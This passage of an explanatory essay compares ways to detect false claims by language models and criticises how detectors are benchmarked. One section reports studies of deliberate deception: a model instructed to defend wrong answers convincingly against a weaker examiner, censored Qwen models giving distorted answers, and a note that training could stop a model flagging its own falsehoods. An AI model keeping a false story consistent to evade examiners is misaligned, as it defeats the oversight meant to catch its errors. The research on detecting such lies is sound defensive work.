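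The calculation also shows why each check needs a known chance of exposing a false claim. If the organiser asks whatever seems interesting, the model's answers may lead the organiser away from the conflict, and a false schedule could pass every check. Then q is 1, and the score never rises. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-up questions as long as the organiser reserves a fixed share of the checks for random draws, but only those draws count towards the guarantee.

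Checking each of the 20 requirements once would be quicker than 59 random checks and would settle the question. Random checks save work only if a false claim is likely to fail many of them. If the schedule violated 5 of the 20 requirements, 11 random checks would be enough.

Some mathematical claims have this property. To test whether C is the product of two matrices A and B, an examiner can choose a random vector t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, the results differ with a probability of at least one half. For instance, the product of

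A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8)

is (19 22; 43 50), with semicolons separating the rows. Suppose a model gives 23 instead of 22. The vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. Five random vectors would miss it with a probability of 1/32, or about 3 percent.

People also make mistakes when checking. If the organiser does each check correctly 90 percent of the time, a false schedule could have up to a 1 − 0.9/20 = 0.955 chance of passing each one, and the number of passes needed rises from 59 to 66. These mistakes affect sound schedules more, because a single mistaken failure is enough to reject them. The chance of making no mistake in 66 checks is 0.9⁶⁶, about 0.1 percent. With 99.9 percent reliability, 59 checks would still be enough, and the chance of making no mistake would be 94 percent. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether people can be that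 reliable.

The 5 percent limit is also not the probability that an accepted schedule is faulty, because that probability depends on how many of the model's schedules are faulty. Suppose every faulty schedule has one violation and every sound one passes. A schedule that passes 59 checks then has a 4.6 percent chance of being faulty if half of the model's schedules are faulty, and a 30 percent chance if 90 percent are.

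### Which factual claims allow a guarantee

This method works only for claims that have a complete list of checks, at least one of which fails if the claim is false. The examiner must also be able to judge the result of each check without taking the examinee's word for it.

An examiner that knows less than the examined model can still check some of its claims, such as the claim that 3691 is prime. If 3691 were not prime, it would be divisible by one of the 17 prime numbers below 60, so the examiner can check the claim with 17 short divisions and no reference work.

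A claim that all 20 works in a bibliography exist also qualifies, but only if the examiner has a library catalogue. Zhang and colleagues also caution that checking a source does not show that the source is right.

Most single facts do not qualify. If the claim is that Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery, an examiner can ask when he built it, what it consisted of and who his rivals were, but no finite list of such questions is certain to include one that the examinee would fail if the claim were false. Because the examinee supplies all the answers, it could pass every question if it has learned a coherent falsehood, so the examiner can only justify setting q to 1.

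An examiner could try to estimate q by asking the same questions about claims already known to be false. If 30 percent of them pass, that is only an average, and a particular claim's chance of passing may be very different. Unstable errors might pass 10 percent of the time and persistent errors 90 percent. Repeating the questions would then quickly eliminate the unstable errors but leave most of the persistent ones, so multiplying by 0.3 for each repetition would greatly underestimate the share of false claims that pass every time.

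### An examinee that keeps a false story consistent

An examinee may also give a false answer when it could give the true one. It then has an advantage over one that is merely mistaken, because it can evade questions that would expose the falsehood and adjust its other answers to fit. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could detect lies, assuming that consistency is easier when telling the truth. Whether that assumption holds depends on how much the examinee has to invent and whether it can see its earlier answers.

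Zhang and colleagues tested a simple case on GPQA Diamond. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. The examiner, Haiku, did not know of this instruction and accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 examinations. When the researchers also told Sonnet that its examiner was a smaller model and asked it to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

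These rates of 6 and 9 percent are lower than the 15 percent for genuine mistakes in the ordinary examinations, where Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers. Cohen and colleagues likewise caught more deliberately wrong answers than genuine errors on most of their question sets. But Sonnet had to defend wrong answers even to easy questions, while its genuine mistakes were presumably on harder ones, where Haiku was also less likely to notice a problem. The test covers two instructions to one model, and a model with practice at deceiving examiners might do much better.

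If a false story contains no contradictions, an examiner can look for other signs. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking the model questions unrelated to the suspected lie, because lying may change how it answers them. A detector can then look for a pattern in those answers, even if none of them contradicts the story. To learn this pattern, someone first has to collect answers from models known to be lying.

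Researchers have usually created such examples by telling or training a model to lie, and the results may not apply to falsehoods that arise in other ways. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that developers trained for ordinary use. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about these subjects and compared the answers with over 1,500 facts they had collected from an uncensored model and checked with another.

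One of their measures resembles a resampling examination. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. The smaller Qwen model revealed 26 percent of the facts. After they trained it to be honest on unrelated subjects, it revealed 73 percent. The training contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned most of them already, and asking ten times before the training had brought out only about a third of those it could state.

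A majority vote is a particularly poor guide here, because the training that produced the false answers also makes them more common. If seven answers deny an event that happened and three describe it, the majority is wrong. Disagreement among the answers would at least alert the examiner to a problem, but it may be more common in the test than in practice. The researchers preferred questions that produced a mixture of true and false answers, because they wanted evidence that the models could give the true ones. A falsehood that a model repeats every time would be harder to notice.

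The same models could often recognise their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model one of its earlier answers as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. The models' verdicts were nearly as good as those of GPT-4.1 mini, the uncensored model that had supplied the facts. This suggests that the training affected what the models said about a subject more than how they judged others' statements about it.

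The researchers also asked the model, in the same conversation, whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased, but this worked less well. It was effective with the larger Qwen model but raised more false alarms. The smaller model said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. An examiner who wants a model's opinion of its answer should therefore ask in a new conversation and not mention where the answer came from.

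Casademunt and colleagues conclude that detecting lies may be surprisingly easy. Their test made it somewhat easier by leaving out answers that were partly true and hard to classify. It also relied on models that would judge answers honestly even though they wouldn't answer honestly themselves. A developer could remove that difference by also training a model to judge its own false answers correct, and an examiner without independent knowledge would then have only the model's consistent answers as evidence.

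## Comparing detectors fairly

Most of the scores quoted so far come from the developers' own tests, and readers can rarely compare them directly. In Kuhn and colleagues' test, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' larger test, it averaged 0.79. The two groups used different models and questions. To label wrong answers, Kuhn and colleagues counted the words each answer shared with the reference answer, while Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers. The lower score is therefore not evidence that the method became less effective.

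### How a comparison is built

A typical comparison has five steps:

1. The researchers choose questions with known reference answers.
2. The examinee answers each question.
3. A person or a program compares each answer with the reference and labels it true or false.
4. Each detector gives each answer a suspicion score without seeing the reference.
5. A metric such as AUROC measures how well the scores separate the false answers from the true ones.

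A different choice at any step can change which detector comes first.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier evaluations, 11 of which used question answering. The reference answers in the common question sets are mostly one or two words long, so these tests reveal little about long texts. Even the same question set can test different abilities. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages. Farquhar and colleagues had models answer the questions from memory, while Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues supplied the passages in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), so a wrong answer there is a reading mistake.

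Some questions have several right answers. One question in AmbigQA, a set of deliberately ambiguous questions, is how many jury members there are in a criminal trial. The accepted answers are 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four in turn has made no mistake, but a resampling detector would flag it.

Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. Tan and colleagues discarded them, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counted them as wrong answers. A detector that does little more than recognise "I don't know" would score better under the second rule.

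Detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in how many false claims they catch at a given false alarm rate. Suppose detector A gives 40 percent of the false claims a higher score than any true claim, and scores the rest no differently from the true ones. Detector B gives 40 percent of the true claims a lower score than any false claim, and scores the rest no differently from the false ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.70. But if the user can accept false alarms on only 5 percent of true claims, A catches 43 percent of the false claims and B catches 8 percent.

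### The mix of errors

AUROC is an average over pairs of one false and one true claim. If a share w of the false claims are persistent errors, then the same share of the pairs contain one, and

AUROC = w × AUROC(persistent) + (1 − w) × AUROC(unstable)

This assumes that both kinds of error are compared with the same true answers. The two subsets in Tan and colleagues' test had equal numbers of true answers, but not necessarily the same ones, so the results below are approximate. They use the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

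| Share of errors that are persistent | Semantic entropy | Token probability | Asking the model whether its answer is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The same three detectors rank differently depending on what share of the errors are persistent. Semantic entropy is the best of the three when few errors are persistent and the worst when most are. Token probability overtakes it when about 27 percent of errors are persistent, and asking the model overtakes it at about 42 percent.

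The detectors' ranking also matters because they need different amounts of computation. Token probability is available from the original answer, while semantic entropy requires generating ten more. Test results on a small model with mostly unstable errors could justify generating the extra answers, but results from the same test on a larger model might not. A single AUROC is therefore hard to apply to a new model unless the researchers also report the share of persistent errors.

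### Labels made by counting shared words

Many papers label answers as true or false using ROUGE-L, a measure originally designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. It divides the length of this sequence by the number of words in the answer and by the number in the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results. A typical rule labels an answer false if the score is below 0.3.

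If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1). "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and is labeled false. Any other answer of six or more words is also labeled false, however accurate it is. The wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra" scores 0.5 and is labeled true.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how much this matters by running six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table shows the AUROC of four detectors for Mistral's answers to real Google searches. Effective rank and EigenScore measure the spread of the model's hidden states, and perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were on average, by the model's own probabilities.

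| Detector | Word-overlap labels | AI judge's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place to first. The researchers report a 45.9 percent drop for perplexity, but they divided by the lower score. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31 percent.

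The gap between a detector's scores under the two kinds of label depends on how the examinee writes. For Llama, semantic entropy's average score was 0.751 with one kind of label and 0.760 with the other. For Mistral, the gap narrowed for four of the five detectors the researchers retested when the prompt included examples of short answers.

Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to find out which labels were better. They agreed with 74 percent of the "false" labels from the judge and 40 percent of those from word overlap. The comparison clearly favours the judge, but neither percentage applies to ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed.

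### Answer length

Word overlap gives long answers lower scores, and so do many detectors. One common detector uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twelve-token answer 0.28. Word overlap is also more likely to label the longer answer "false", and when it does, the detector appears to have found an error even if the answer is right.

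Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this kind of shared bias changes the ranking of detectors, whereas random labelling mistakes do not. They compared eight detection methods on four models and four question sets, using seven ways of labelling answers. Four people also judged each of 450 answers. AI judges agreed best with the human judgements, while most measures based on word overlap or word-vector similarity agreed poorly.

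Two detectors in their test simply measured the length of the answer. Length competed well with the real detectors under the word-overlap labels, but came last under the judges' labels. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a better result for length even with a judge:

| Detector | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
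| Length of a single answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

The researchers write that such simple measures rival or exceed semantic entropy. They do on some question sets, but semantic entropy had the higher average for both models. Counting refusals as wrong may also have helped the length measures, since a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer. Length seems to be a real sign of error in some tests and an artefact in others, so a comparison needs to include it as a baseline. Measuring length takes almost no computation, so a detector that can't beat it is hard to justify.

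### Choosing and checking the judges

Researchers can make a favoured detector look better by choosing a labelling method that suits it. To measure this effect, Ielanskyi and colleagues recorded how often each of 14 detectors ranked in the top three, both when they averaged over several AI judges and when they picked the labels that suited it best.

| Method | Average over several judges | Most favourable labels |
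| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 25% | 38% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Least likely token | 13% | 50% |

With convenient labels, a paper could present answer length as one of the three best detectors more than half of the time.

Even random labelling mistakes make comparisons harder, because they pull every score towards 0.5. If a share p of the labels are wrong at random, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is

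AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

When true and false answers are equally common, mislabeling 5 percent of them lowers a detector's measured AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77. The loss is greater when false answers are rare. If only 10 percent of the answers are false, the same rate of mislabeling puts so many true answers among those labeled false that the measured AUROC falls to 0.70. A detector tested on a very accurate model can therefore score poorly because of labeling errors.

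Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the AUROC separately for each of several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC can reach 0.04, and averaging over four judges roughly halves it. Effective rank beat semantic entropy by 0.005 or less in Wang and colleagues' test. Two detectors scored on the same labels share some of this variation, but a lead that small is still weak evidence that one is better.

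A judge can also share mistakes with a detector. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the detector's score if the same model is used for both. In Tan and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 70B labelled all the answers and was also the second model that helped detect Qwen2.5 14B's errors. A manual check found only one wrong label in 300, so the effect was probably small in that test. Cross-examination is more prone to this problem because an examiner and a judge do similar work and may both accept the same popular falsehood.

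Human labels contain mistakes too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two collections of news summaries in which people had marked statements that the article did not support. These labels measure faithfulness to the article rather than factual truth. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same summaries, and two people reviewed cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the original label. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other. On the smaller collection, correcting the labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy from 88 to 96 percent.

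The procedure favoured the models, however. The reviewers, who were two of the paper's authors, saw the models' reasons before deciding. If they could not agree, a vote that included the two models decided the outcome. The reviewers also left alone every label that both models had accepted, so any mistake the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. A better check would hide the models' verdicts from the reviewers and include a random sample of undisputed cases.

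### What the broad comparisons found

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) collected many detectors in one program. Santilli and colleagues suspect that biased labels inflated the ranking of one method, the probability of the whole answer, in the early results. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, extended the program to 29 methods and eleven tasks, including question answering, translation, summarization and checking individual claims in four languages. They rate the computation required as high for every resampling method and low for most methods based on token probabilities, and write that the low-computation methods often do about as well.

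Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, made a more recent comparison. They tested 13 methods on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, with seven question sets. All the methods drew on the same sampled answers, usually ten per question, so no method could win by using more samples. Besides semantic entropy, the main ones were:

- A version of semantic entropy that does not sort answers into groups, but uses the degree of similarity between each pair.
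- CoCoA, which multiplies the improbability of the original answer by its average difference in meaning from the samples.
- TopK, which combines the model's uncertainty about each token with the variation in its confidence from one answer to the next.
- Stacked, a classifier that combines differences in meaning with many measures based on token probabilities. It learns from labelled answers to other questions in the same set.

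The table shows the AUROC for GPT-5.4, with one version each of CoCoA and Stacked. The averages in the last row give each question set equal weight.

| Question set | Semantic entropy | Without groups | CoCoA | TopK | Stacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.580 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.670 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.694 | 0.560 | 0.630 |
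| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.681 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.621 | 0.745 | 0.660 |
| Long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.685 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.812 | 0.808 |
| Average | 0.550 | 0.647 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.684 |

TopK's average is slightly higher than the trained classifier's. For GPT-5.4, TopK measures only how much the model's average log-probability varies across its ten answers, because OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate for each token. Across all four models, some version of Stacked won or shared first place in 11 of the 26 valid comparisons, CoCoA in seven and TopK in five. Semantic entropy and its variants won one.

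Semantic entropy did much worse than in Farquhar and colleagues' test, but Pawar and colleagues used a different version, which grouped answers by the similarity of their vectors instead of by entailment. This can easily put two answers that differ only in a date or a digit in the same group. On the cheques, an AUROC of exactly 0.500 suggests that the software put all the answers to each question into one group. The version without groups scored 0.774 on the same answers, so the grouping had removed useful differences between them.

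The ranking is also uncertain. The question sets had at most 200 questions each, and the one on long documents had 30. On every set, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered the average AUROC of the Stacked classifiers from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA but raised it from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA. Only two of the sets, AmbigQA and the one on finance and law, required the models to answer without any supplied text or image, so the comparison mostly tests how well the methods detect misreadings of supplied material rather than false beliefs about the world.

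Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, compared detectors across English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They tested four Mistral and Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on facts such as the capital of a county and on multiple-choice questions about science and the humanities. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in every language.

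The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question in the same language. When Datta and colleagues trained them on English answers about capitals and tested them in Urdu, the average AUROC of one version fell from about 0.80 to about 0.52, close to chance. They also used a version of SelfCheckGPT that counted words, which did worse in Manakul and colleagues' original test than asking a language model.

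They emphasise that detectors' scores fall less than the models' accuracy in languages with little training data. In the capitals test, the models' accuracy was 58 percent lower in Hindi than in English, while the AUROC of the classifier based on neuron activations was only 10 percent lower. But guessing at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a fall from 0.79 to 0.71 removes more than a quarter of the detector's advantage over chance. The mix of errors probably also differs between languages, so equal scores would not necessarily mean equally good detection.

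None of these comparisons includes an examiner that asks follow-up questions, so they provide no direct evidence about whether cross-examination beats resampling. The closest method in LM-Polygraph prompts the model to state its confidence in a second turn. The comparisons do give reason to doubt that a method that uses more computation is always better, since token probabilities, which are available only if the provider reveals them, were often competitive.

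### The same number of queries

A fair comparison also has to account for how much compute each method uses. The table gives typical amounts for checking one claim with the settings described earlier.

| Method | New answers from the examinee | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 1 | None |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 18 to 90 entailment checks |
| SAC3 with one model | 10 | Writing and checking the rewordings, then 10 comparisons |
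| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 20 | 20 judgements |
| One cross-examination | 6 or 7 | Writing the questions and giving a verdict |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | About 20 | Three verdicts, and more questions to write |

The natural comparison for three cross-examinations is therefore SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples, which Cohen and colleagues did not test. Results from the closest comparisons using similar compute are mixed. In Sedoc and colleagues' test, eight repeated answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than an examination with about six calls. Madhwal and colleagues found that comparing direct and step-by-step answers worked better than resampling for three models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

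If a comparison allows 20 answers per question, it may be more useful to ask how best to use the second ten. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, going from ten samples to 20 raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy by less than 0.02. Following the first ten samples with ten reworded or follow-up questions would therefore be better if it raised the average by 0.02. These questions could also expose some persistent errors, which more samples at the same settings rarely do.

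Detectors that use the same number of answers can still differ in computation and waiting time. In a conversation, the examinee has to process the earlier exchange again each time it replies, unless the provider stores it. If each question and answer takes 60 tokens, seven separate exchanges amount to 420 tokens, while seven turns in one conversation amount to 60 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 1,680. A detector can resample answers in parallel, but it has to wait for the previous answer before asking a follow-up question. A comparison should therefore report tokens and waiting time alongside the number of calls.

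### A specification for a fair test

A test that could settle whether cross-examination is worth its cost would need the following:

1. **Current models.** Several current models from different developers answer the same factual questions from memory.
2. **Independent labels.** At least two judges label the answers, and neither is the examinee or the examiner. People check a random sample without seeing the judges' verdicts.
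3. **Separate results for each kind of error.** The researchers use one set of repeated answers to sort the errors into unstable and persistent, and a different set to run the detectors. They sort the true claims in the same way, so that a detector can't gain merely because the true answers vary more or less than the false ones.
4. **A fixed false-alarm rate.** Using separate questions, they set each detector's threshold to reject 5 percent of true claims. They then report the share of each kind of error it catches and the false-alarm rate on the test itself.
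5. **Equal budgets.** Each method gets the same number of answers, for example 20, and the same total number of tokens.
6. **Simple baselines.** These include answer length, token probability where available, and an examiner that judges the claim without asking anything. If the researchers report F1, they also give the F1 of rejecting everything.

Such a test would have to be much larger than most of those above. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of the questions wrong and half of its errors are persistent. With 2,000 questions, there would be 100 persistent errors. If a detector caught half of them, the 95 percent margin of error on that share would be about 10 percentage points either way. With 200 questions, there would be only ten persistent errors, and the margin would be about 31 points.
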